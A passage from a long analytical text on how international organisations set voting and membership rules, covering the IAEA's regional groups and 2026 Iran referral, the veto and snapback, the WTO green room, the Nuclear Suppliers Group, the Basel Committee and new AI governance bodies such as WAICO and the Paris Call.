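The statute lists the eight regions but does not say which countries belong to each. Each regional group decides which countries to admit, and a country that no group accepts cannot stand for any of the 22 elected seats. Edwards (2026), in *Regional Groupings and the Distribution of Political Power in International Organizations*, points out that existing members have a reason to refuse newcomers, who would compete with them for seats.

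Kazakhstan produces more uranium than any other country, yet it spent more than thirty years in the agency without a regional group. It joined the Far East group in November 2025, after negotiations that began in 2009, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025). The group now has eight members but only one guaranteed elected seat on the Board. A document on the IAEA's website records that South Korea had supported Kazakhstan's entry on condition that its own status on the Board did not suffer.

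Five countries have joined groups since 2023, reducing the number outside from 17 to 12, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts*. The Board's decisions apply to the remaining 12, which can vote on the budget in the General Conference but have no part in the Board's work on it or in the Board's choice of Director General.

In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board and place every member state in a region. Two thirds of member states must accept the amendment before it takes effect. In 2023, according to the Arms Control Association, 64 of 174 had accepted it, short of the 116 needed. It was still not in force in 2026. States that already have good access to the Board have little reason to accept it quickly.

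### Iran, the Board and the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its safeguards obligations, which let the IAEA check that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* explains that the remaining member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions. The resolution would have passed even if all eight abstaining states had opposed it, but under consensus Russia or China could have blocked it alone.

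In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (2026). Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

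The September vote did not restore access. Iran's mission complained that the Board had adopted a political resolution "nonconsensually". Its ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible, and its president offered inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that in late October inspectors were working at the Bushehr power plant but at none of Iran's other declared facilities. The vote's effect is hard to isolate because Iran had been refusing access since the attacks.

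The report's impact depends on the Security Council, where Russia and China each have a veto. In two votes in the autumn of 2026, the same division led to opposite results.

| Security Council vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September, to extend the mandate of experts who monitor sanctions on Iran | 11 | 2 (Russia and China) | 2 | Failed because of the vetoes |
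| 27 October, to put Iran on the agenda | 11 | 2 (Russia and China) | 2 | Passed, because no veto applies to procedure |

Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports the first result, and Anews reports the second. The Council could therefore hear the head of the IAEA describe the problem, but it could not keep its own experts at work. The General Assembly met on 1 October to examine the vetoes, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but it cannot overturn them. The United States announced plans for a separate panel that other countries could join, although JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* notes that the US ambassador did not say how the panel would work.

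A veto does not protect a state if the allies who hold it let the Council act. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not comply. Russia and China could have vetoed these measures but chose not to.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to get round the veto by changing the default outcome. The agreement lifted the UN sanctions, but if a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken its commitments, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep the relief (UN News, 2025). This procedure is known as "snapback". Russia could have vetoed new sanctions, but to prevent the old ones from returning it needed nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or the United States.

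Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure in 2025, and the proposal to continue the relief failed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. But Russia and China deny that the Europeans had the right to trigger snapback and do not accept that the sanctions are in force. Their veto in September then removed the panel that would have reported violations. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Russia has promised to keep opposing the restored measures. Reversing the default meant that supporters of sanctions relief were the ones who needed votes, but it could not make Russia and China enforce the sanctions.

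### The Baruch Plan and the price of membership

In 1946 American negotiators tried to remove the veto from nuclear enforcement. That June, Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had created in January. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and license and inspect the others. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. A state that broke the rules would face punishment, and Baruch insisted that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

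The Soviet Union objected that giving up its veto, as the American plan required, would place it under the control of a hostile majority. The commission had twelve members, and only Poland reliably sided with Moscow. Inspectors would enter Soviet territory while the United States still had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would be unable to block a vote for sanctions or even war against it. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto and proposed that states should first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

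Baruch argued that a state would have little reason to trust a ban if its most dangerous rival could break it and then veto the penalty. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier American version of the plan, thought the demand for automatic punishment added nothing and would drive the Soviet Union away. If a great power secretly built bombs, the others would have to decide whether to risk war, regardless of the voting rules.

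It is uncertain whether a compromise on the veto would have saved the plan. Stalin was already building a bomb, and foreign ownership and inspection of Soviet facilities may have been just as unacceptable to him. But the vote of ten to none shows that a majority achieves little without a state whose cooperation it needs.

Similar reasoning produced the veto in the Security Council. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, many smaller states tried to limit it, and the great powers replied that without it there would be no organisation. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, and the UN's founders wanted to avoid a repeat. The veto also prevents the Council from ordering military action against a nuclear power, which might cause the large war that the UN exists to prevent. Maggi and Morelli similarly expect only the more powerful members to have vetoes, because weaker members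 can do less to punish them.

The main drawback of a veto is that a great power can use it to protect its allies as well as itself. No one accused Russia or China of breaking nuclear safeguards in 2026, or proposed using force against them. Avoiding a great-power war is therefore a weaker justification for their veto of an expert panel than for a veto of military action against Russia. A veto may also outlast the conditions that justified it, since the permanent members can block any amendment that would remove it.

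Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, argue that vetoes long helped to keep dissatisfied states in international organisations and encouraged members to deliberate. They write that Western powers, now losing influence, increasingly use vetoes and threats to leave to extort concessions or sabotage decisions. They suggest giving both declining and rising powers special vetoes or senior posts, and penalising powerful members that leave. This might keep the major powers in, but it would also let more states obstruct decisions, and it is not obvious how the remaining members would collect a penalty from a great power that had left.

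The case for a veto therefore depends on how much the organisation needs the state that demands one, and on which decisions the veto covers. After the UN Atomic Energy Commission failed, the United States and the Soviet Union helped to found the IAEA on different terms, and both joined. The IAEA's Board can find a violation by majority vote over the objections of any great power, but binding sanctions remain with the Security Council, where permanent members can veto them. The UN Charter also limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful ways to settle it, but not when it votes on sanctions or the use of force.

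## Small groups that write rules for others

The twelve states that agreed on the IAEA's draft statute in 1956 had to submit it to a larger conference, where other states could vote on it. States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision have no vote on those groups' rules, but many follow them anyway.

A restricted group that drafts inside a large body must submit its text to the full membership, which can reject it, but a club outside any larger body can adopt rules on its own. The club's rules may still affect other states if its members control something those states need, such as nuclear fuel or access to major financial markets.

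### The WTO's green room

The WTO's green room meetings are named after the director-general's conference room in Geneva. The director-general, or the minister who chairs a conference, invites some 20 to 40 of the WTO's 166 members to negotiate at these meetings. No WTO treaty specifies who is invited. The United States and the European Union always attend, along with other large traders such as Japan, China, India and Brazil. Countries with a special interest in the subject are usually invited too, as are the coordinators of larger groups, such as the African members and the least developed countries.

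The practical reason for these meetings is to save time. If all 166 members spoke for five minutes each, one round of comments would take almost 14 hours. Delegates also find it easier to tell 30 others what they would accept than to tell a full meeting.

A text usually goes through the following steps:

1. The chair of a negotiation prepares a draft, with square brackets around the passages in dispute.
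2. The green room tries to agree on wording that removes the brackets.
3. The chair circulates the revised draft to every member.
4. Members discuss it in an informal meeting of all delegations.
5. The General Council or a ministerial conference adopts it, if nobody formally objects.

States excluded from the small group keep a veto, but, as Steinberg observed, they see the text too late to change much of it. At a conference they may have only hours to study it, and objecting to one paragraph can defeat a package that contains something they want.

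At the Seattle conference of 1999, African ministers complained that the organisers had marginalised them, and said they could not join a consensus under those conditions. Latin American and Caribbean countries made similar protests. The conference collapsed without launching the planned round of negotiations. The United States and the European Union also disagreed about farm subsidies, so the protests may not have been decisive, but they showed that a deal among the invited members might fail when it needed the consent of the full membership.

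In 2000 the chair of the WTO General Council, Kåre Bryn of Norway, summed up how members wanted small meetings to work. Convenors should announce them to everyone and report the results promptly. Members with an interest should be able to put their case, and no delegation should speak for others without their agreement. Members kept the small meetings, and the guidelines gave excluded states no right to attend.

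Developing countries also organised themselves to gain a place in the green room. Shortly before the Cancún conference of 2003, Brazil, India, China, South Africa and others formed a group to oppose a joint American and European draft on agriculture. At a green room meeting of about 30 ministers, African and other poor countries refused to open negotiations on subjects such as investment, and the conference then ended. Wider representation meant that the green room reflected more accurately what the full membership would accept, but agreement was no easier to reach.

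A very small group does not guarantee agreement either. In July 2008 the director-general tried to settle the main issues among seven members: Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Japan and the United States. The talks failed, mostly because India and the United States disagreed about when poor countries could raise farm tariffs to protect their farmers from a surge of imports.

The veto at the final step has become harder to get around. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making* describes an investment agreement backed by 126 members, 90 of them developing countries. Its supporters brought it to the General Council six times between March 2024 and February 2025, and were frustrated that one member with unrelated grievances could keep it out of the rulebook. More than three quarters of the members supported it. That is enough to adopt an official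 interpretation of a WTO treaty, according to South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), but not to add an agreement of this kind.

### Why a club might start small

A club can avoid this problem by leaving out reluctant states until it has set its rules. In "Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism" (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that an organisation that admits the most willing states first and the others later will tend to end up with deeper rules than one that starts with everyone.

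Suppose eleven states must choose one cut in pollution that applies to all of them. The most willing state wants a 55% cut, the next 50%, and so on down to 5%. The states raise the cut five percentage points at a time, and each change needs the support of two thirds of them.

| Members | Votes needed for a change | Resulting cut |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven from the start | 8 | 20% |
| The five most willing | 4 | 40% |
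| The same five, after the other six have joined | 8 | 40% |

If all eleven states start together, they stop at 20%, because a stricter rule takes eight votes and only seven states want one. If the five most willing states start alone, they can reach 40%. Once the other six have joined, seven of the eleven would like a weaker rule, but weakening it also takes eight votes, so it stays at 40%. The order of admission therefore doubles the depth of the rule, although each state wants the same thing in both cases.

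This protection no longer holds if a twelfth state joins that also wants a cut of less than 40%, because eight of the twelve members then favour a weaker rule and can pass one. Consensus would protect the 40% cut better, since any founder could block a change, but it would also let any newcomer stop the club from requiring a deeper cut. A club that expects to tighten its rules repeatedly therefore has more reason to admit members carefully than one that needs to set a rule only once.

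The example also assumes that the reluctant states will join. A state that wants a 5% cut has no reason to accept 40% unless membership brings it some other benefit.

#### Rules that differ between members

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that the argument depends on every member having to accept the same policy. If the eleven states could promise different cuts, the five most willing could still promise 40% while the least willing state promised 10%. Excluding that state would then lose its 10% cut and gain nothing.

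In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a list of participants and a separate policy for each. Any state on the list can reject the proposal, which starts another round. Because the policies can differ, adding a reluctant state does not force the others to do less.

Several large agreements fit this account. The Kyoto Protocol gave industrial countries different greenhouse gas targets. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner, began with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies at the time. Its founders invited a wide range of states, and India, one of the most protectionist, soon joined. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited.

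Adding members later may still make an agreement shallower. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines the GATT and the WTO, where researchers can measure depth by how much membership increases trade. Both increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect eventually became statistically insignificant as more countries joined. This supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's concern about size. However, later members also differed from the founders in wealth and trade policy, so the number of members may not be the only cause of the decline.

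#### Outsiders who gain by staying out

A club has more difficulty growing when outsiders benefit from its rules. Suppose each state that cuts its pollution brings every state a benefit of 1, at a cost to itself of 3. If all eleven states take part, each gains 8. A state that leaves still receives 10 from the others' cuts and pays nothing, so it gains 2 by leaving. Every other member has the same incentive to leave, so the agreement collapses.

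The club can prevent this by withholding a benefit or imposing a penalty. In the example, any penalty above 2 makes leaving unprofitable. Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) studied the same problem with a model of the world economy. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions in the model hardly reduced emissions. Small trade penalties on countries outside the club could sustain a large coalition that reduced them much more.

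Penalties are easier to apply in some fields than others. Gilligan points out that a country can charge members lower tariffs than non-members, but it cannot keep one stockpile of biological weapons for members and another for everyone else. A club that reduces a global danger therefore needs to offer its members a separate benefit, such as trade or technology, to persuade reluctant states to join.

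### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive that used plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London the next year to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. They wanted to stop suppliers from competing for sales by asking for weaker safeguards. The group, known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had grown to 15 members by 1978, when it published its guidelines, and now has 48.

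The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty or secretariat of its own. Members decide by consensus, and each applies the guidelines through its national export laws. They consider whether a prospective member can supply nuclear goods, follows the guidelines, enforces export controls and complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or an equivalent agreement. A new member thus accepts the existing rules before it has a say in changing them, as in the model of sequential admission.

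The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group started with modest rules. The 1978 guidelines required safeguards on what a supplier sold but let the buyer keep its other facilities free from inspection. The United States and Canada had wanted stricter rules, but France and West Germany had resisted. The group did not require most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities until 1992, when it was much larger. It also began to control dual-use goods that year. Inspectors had discovered the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and this probably did more to strengthen the rules than the order in which states had joined.

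#### The exemption for India

India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, so the 1992 rule excluded it from most nuclear trade. In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that wanted conditions, including an automatic end to trade if India tested another weapon. On 5 September India's foreign minister reaffirmed India's voluntary moratorium on testing. The group approved the exemption the next day, after intense American lobbying and without an automatic penalty for a test.

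Any of the objectors could have stopped the decision, but they would have had to hold out against India, and against the United States and other countries that wanted to sell reactors. Because the decision required consensus, they had time to obtain a political assurance from India, but they did not get the condition they had originally asked for.

Supporters of the exemption could cite India's promise to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. Opponents replied that India had received a benefit meant for states that gave up nuclear weapons. Both were right about part of the deal, since inspectors gained access to more civilian reactors but the other eight reactors stayed outside safeguards.

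India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. China, which joined only in 2004, has opposed its admission, arguing that members must first agree on how to treat countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India follows the group's guidelines but still has no vote on them.

#### Is it a cartel?

Developing countries have long complained that nuclear exporters act as a cartel. The NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for the fullest possible exchange of it. From a buyer's point of view, the suppliers added conditions to that bargain without giving buyers a vote.

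An economic cartel restricts supply or fixes prices to raise its members' profits. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts some sales, but its members still compete for customers. In 2009, for example, a South Korean consortium beat a French one to a contract to build reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The cartel complaint is therefore more convincing as an objection to who writes the rules than as an explanation of prices.

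Suppliers can also evade or reinterpret the rules. China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. China said that an agreement made before it joined the group covered the sales. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network that obtained parts from companies in several countries. These failures show how a supplier outside the rules, or a member willing to interpret them loosely, can profit from other suppliers' restraint. They do not prove that the group is ineffective, because nobody can count the sales that the guidelines prevented.

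### The Basel Committee

The West German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, leaving banks in other countries with unpaid foreign exchange deals. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich countries, created the Basel Committee later that year to improve cooperation between banking supervisors. Its members decide by consensus, and its standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

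The best-known early standard, published in 1988 and later called Basel I, required international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Officials from twelve countries belonged to the committee, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of the standard.

Non-members adopted the standard partly so their banks could do business in members' markets and partly to reassure foreign investors. These benefits were therefore easier to withhold from outsiders than the benefits of a cleaner atmosphere. Non-members were free to refuse, but refusing could make it harder for their banks to get the foreign licences or loans they needed.

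#### Did the standards suit countries outside the committee?

Basel I treated loans to banks differently depending on whether the borrowing bank's country belonged to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. A bank that lent $100 million to a bank outside the OECD needed $1.6 million of capital if the loan lasted no more than a year, but $8 million if it lasted longer. If the borrowing bank was in an OECD country, the lender needed $1.6 million however long the loan lasted.

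Basel I made short loans to banks in developing countries cheaper for the lender than long ones. Lenders can quickly stop renewing short loans, as many did during the Asian financial crisis of 1997, so critics think the rule made borrowing countries more vulnerable. The rule was at most one cause of the crisis, because governments in the region had also encouraged foreign borrowing and tried to hold their exchange rates steady. The developing countries affected by the rule had no seat on the committee that wrote it.

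Basel II, published in 2004, allowed large banks to calculate risks with their own models and relied more on credit ratings. Many poor countries had few rated companies and few supervisors who could check a bank's model. The committee also offered simpler methods, which fits Gilligan's point that members of an agreement need not all do the same thing. Yet a regulator might choose a complex method to impress investors even when a simpler one suited its banks better.

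*The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), edited by the political scientist Emily Jones, examines how regulators in Africa, Asia and Latin America responded to the Basel standards. Its case studies find that regulators adopted the standards to reassure investors, help domestic banks expand abroad, and follow their peers or the advice of international institutions. Some governments adopted rules on paper but enforced them weakly. Widespread adoption is therefore poor evidence that the standards suited those countries.

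#### The 2009 expansion

After the global financial crisis, the G20 governments called on the bodies that set financial standards to admit more emerging economies. In 2009 the Basel Committee grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27. The new members included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia and South Africa.

Doubling the committee's membership did not prevent it from soon agreeing on a much stricter standard. Basel III, published in 2010, raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-adjusted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5%. However, a recent disaster had changed what the members wanted, as had happened in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1992.

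The committee's reviews also suggest that founders are not always more committed than newcomers. In 2013 it judged China's capital rules compliant with Basel III. A year later it found the European Union's "materially non-compliant", although nine EU countries had belonged to the committee before the expansion. These reviews compared written rules with the standard and did not measure how safe the banks were.

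The new members had a say in later standards, but influence also depended on having enough specialists to follow the technical work. The older members had more experience of that work. Most countries that use the standards are still not members. The committee consults some of them, so they can point out problems but have no veto.

### Who may enter the AI groups

International groups on AI have so far mostly produced declarations, voluntary codes and research. They differ more in their membership rules than in their powers. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compare 15 AI agreements and institutions by how they admit participants and what they emphasise. Groups that select members for shared values tend to focus on rights and safety, while those open to all states give more weight to sovereignty and development.

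| Group | Who may enter | How participants agree | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 countries and the European Union | Consensus | A voluntary code for AI developers |
| Global Partnership on AI | Countries that support the OECD's AI principles, with members' approval | Normally by agreement of all members | Research and policy advice |
| Network of national AI institutes | Selected governments with suitable institutes or offices | Voluntary cooperation | Joint tests and technical guidance |
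| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any state, with its Council's approval | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Cooperation, training and coordination of rules |
| Paris Call | States and companies that accept the text | Signature | Voluntary commitments |

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) began the Hiroshima process in 2023. That October they published principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 they created a wider "Friends Group" of nearly 50 countries and regions. Its members could endorse the code and discuss its use, but the G7 had already written it. This arrangement resembles the Basel Committee before 2009, except that nobody has made following the Hiroshima code a condition of doing business in G7 markets.

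Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. They linked membership to human rights and shared democratic values, and brought in experts from companies, universities and civil society. In 2024 the partnership joined with the OECD, bringing its membership to 44. It now includes countries such as India, Brazil and Senegal, so selecting members by shared values has not limited it to rich states.

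The network of national AI institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. The countries included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes the network's cooperation on joint testing of frontier models. A restricted group is practical for this work because participants need technical staff and may have to share sensitive information. Their test results do not bind any government or developer.

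#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

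By August, WAICO had 37 signatories, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen were in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India or any member of the European Union. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the signatories account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Apart from China, few of them have advanced AI industries.

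Guey and colleagues see WAICO as an example of "competitive regime creation", in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build new ones. The case for starting small leaves out this risk. If another power offers excluded states a group of their own, they may neither wait for admission nor adopt the club's rules. The two sides overlap, however. Kenya was a founding member of both WAICO and the network of national institutes, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI.

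When Guey and colleagues wrote in June 2026, hardly anything had been published about WAICO's institutions and procedures, but the July agreement filled many of the gaps. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that a Council of all members makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. The Council's quorum is two thirds of the members. It must first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

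With 29 members, a valid meeting would need at least 20, and if only 20 attended and all of them voted, 14 could pass a decision. With 38 members, the figures would be 26 and 18. Magliveras gives 13 votes for the first case, but that is just short of the required two thirds of 20. In either case, fewer than half of all members could decide for the organisation, although opponents could attend and vote against the decision.

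The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and if neither abstained, both would have to vote in favour to pass a decision. Early members could therefore set the procedures and budget before most signatories had joined. This is a form of sequential admission, but the order depends on how quickly states ratify rather than how willing they are to accept deep rules.

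*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China has already ratified and puts the number of founding members at 38. Klerk.ru reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. At most one more ratification is therefore needed.

China has one vote in the Council and no formal veto. Its influence is more likely to come from having proposed the organisation, hosting the headquarters and having more AI technology to offer than most other members. The agreement also allows WAICO to accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A member that supplies much of the funding or technology could have more influence than its single vote gives it.

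WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include training, matching suppliers with users, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. The agreement's emphasis on cooperation makes this uncertain, and binding rules would probably make some states less willing to join.

#### The Paris Call and the summits

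Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

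Including companies brings in some of the organisations that would have to change their behaviour. But a developer that does not sign can benefit from shared warnings and greater public confidence in AI without having to meet the commitments. The Paris Call has no penalty like the one in Nordhaus's model, so signatories must rely mainly on reputation to attract the others.

Much larger groups have agreed to texts with similarly little force. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the summits have no permanent secretariat or formal system for checking whether participants keep their promises. Each host also has considerable freedom to decide who attends and what they discuss. Civil society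 groups took part in New Delhi, for example, but had little influence on the main decisions.

### The 118 absent states

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI checked which states took part in seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven states took part in all of them, while 118 of the UN's 193 members, mainly in the global South, took part in none.

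The seven initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles on AI, the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations, and declarations or statements by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Only the G7's seven member states could have taken part in all of them, so the share of UN members that took part in none, 61%, is more informative than the number that took part in all.

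The count measures whether a state joined or endorsed at least one initiative on this list, not how much it influenced the text or whether the text bound it. A country that signed the Bletchley declaration counts as a participant even if it suggested no wording, and most of the seven initiatives produced only voluntary commitments.

The result also depends on which initiatives the advisory body chose. Its list leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states at the time adopted, and regional work such as the African Union's AI strategy. The 118 states were missing from a group of initiatives in which rich countries had played a leading part, not from every international discussion of AI.

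The figure is now out of date. More than 90 states signed the New Delhi declaration, but only 75 had taken part in any of the seven initiatives, so some of the signatories must have come from the 118. Signing a declaration is a low standard, however, and Natorski, using a stricter one, finds that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important international work on AI. Joining WAICO gives a state a vote in a permanent organisation, which is more than a signature at a summit, but no say in what the G7 asks of American developers.

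## What comparative studies find about speed, participation and results

International organisations differ in much more than their voting rules, so comparing a few of them cannot isolate the effect of a rule. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by comparing dozens or even hundreds of organisations. They find that organisations that use majority voting tend to make somewhat more decisions, and that delegates rate organisations that work by consensus as less able to solve problems. It is much less certain whether voting rules change what happens outside the organisations' meetings.

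### Which organisations choose which rule

Blake and Payton used their data on 266 organisations to estimate how the choice of voting rule varies with an organisation's purpose and founders. The predicted chance of weighted voting was 76 percentage points higher for a bank or fund, and 30 points higher for a body that regulates a commodity such as oil. It was only eight points higher when the founders included a major power. The predicted chance of unanimity, which in these data includes consensus, was 48 points higher for security organisations and 36 points higher for economic organisations other than banks and commodity bodies.

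Organisations with more founding members were also less likely to choose unanimity. The chance was about 50% with five founding members, about 25% with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. Blake and Payton could not find the voting rules of another 68 organisations, which were less often economic bodies or founded by a major power.

Australia was the only founder of the International Bauxite Association that was not a developing country. It wanted unanimity, and the other founders accepted this to make sure it would join. More generally, Daßler and colleagues find that the more unequal the founders' power, the more likely a founding treaty is to contain vetoes or a right to leave. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, argue that the number of members and the range of subjects limit how far states will give up their vetoes.

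Researchers disagree about whether democracies choose different voting rules from autocracies. Blake and Payton found no significant link between how democratic the founders were and the rule they chose. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, find a relationship between members' political systems and an organisation's design in general-purpose organisations, but not in single-task ones. A sample that mixes the two kinds could easily miss the effect, so the results may not conflict.

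Founders choose a voting rule to fit the problem, so a simple comparison of organisations can be very misleading. For example, a customs body might pass 40 decisions a year by majority and 36 if it required unanimity, while a defence alliance might pass five by unanimity and six if it used majority voting. Comparing the two would show eight times as many decisions under majority voting. Most of that gap would come from their different subjects, since moving from unanimity to majority voting would raise output by only 11% in the customs body and 20% in the alliance.

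### Majority voting and the number of decisions

One way to reduce this problem is to compare each organisation with its own past. A study related to Sommerer and Tallberg's count of policies does this for 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. Half are global and half regional, and half have a single task while the rest cover many subjects. The researchers counted the decisions of each organisation's main body, such as the Council of the European Union. They then divided the logarithm of each year's count by its average in all earlier years, so a score above 1 means the body is making more decisions than it used to. This keeps the European Union, which passes several hundred decisions a year, from outweighing the International Whaling Commission, which passes about a dozen.

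The study measures voting rules with an index of "pooling", or how far states have given up their individual vetoes. Simple majority voting scores highest and unanimity lowest. An increase in the index from 0.12 (a quarter of the way up the ranking of organisations) to 0.37 (three quarters of the way up) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term output score. On a logarithmic scale, that would take a body that normally passes ten decisions a year to roughly 14, and one that passes 50 to roughly 86.

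This effect is large but not very robust. It was no longer statistically significant in models that did not adjust for events affecting all organisations in the same year, or in models that did not compare each organisation with itself. In the short term, more majority voting helped only organisations that already used it widely, such as the African Union in 2004. The estimated short-term effect was negative for organisations that had mostly worked by consensus, such as the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991.

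It is also hard to separate the effects of majority voting from those of other changes made at the same time. More than two thirds of the reforms in the data altered at least two of three features: voting rules, the powers of independent officials and courts, and access for outside groups. Governments may also agree to majority voting when they want to do more together. The European Union's output score rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, between 2010 and 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the Council and made many other changes.

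In the study of 30 organisations, the number of members had no clear effect in the main analysis, a positive effect in one alternative version and a negative effect in another, although theorists expect cooperation to be harder with more members. These results give little support to the idea that cutting membership will by itself make a body work faster.

#### Long pauses and sudden changes

A yearly average can obscure when an organisation acts. Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2016) examined nearly 20,000 decisions by five general-purpose organisations between 1980 and 2015. In all five, agenda topics stayed much the same for long periods and then shifted abruptly. They link this pattern to "institutional friction", which depends on the decision rules, the number of members and how much their preferences differ. A body with a demanding decision rule may therefore neglect a new problem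 for years and then take many measures at once, as the Basel Committee did after the financial crisis.

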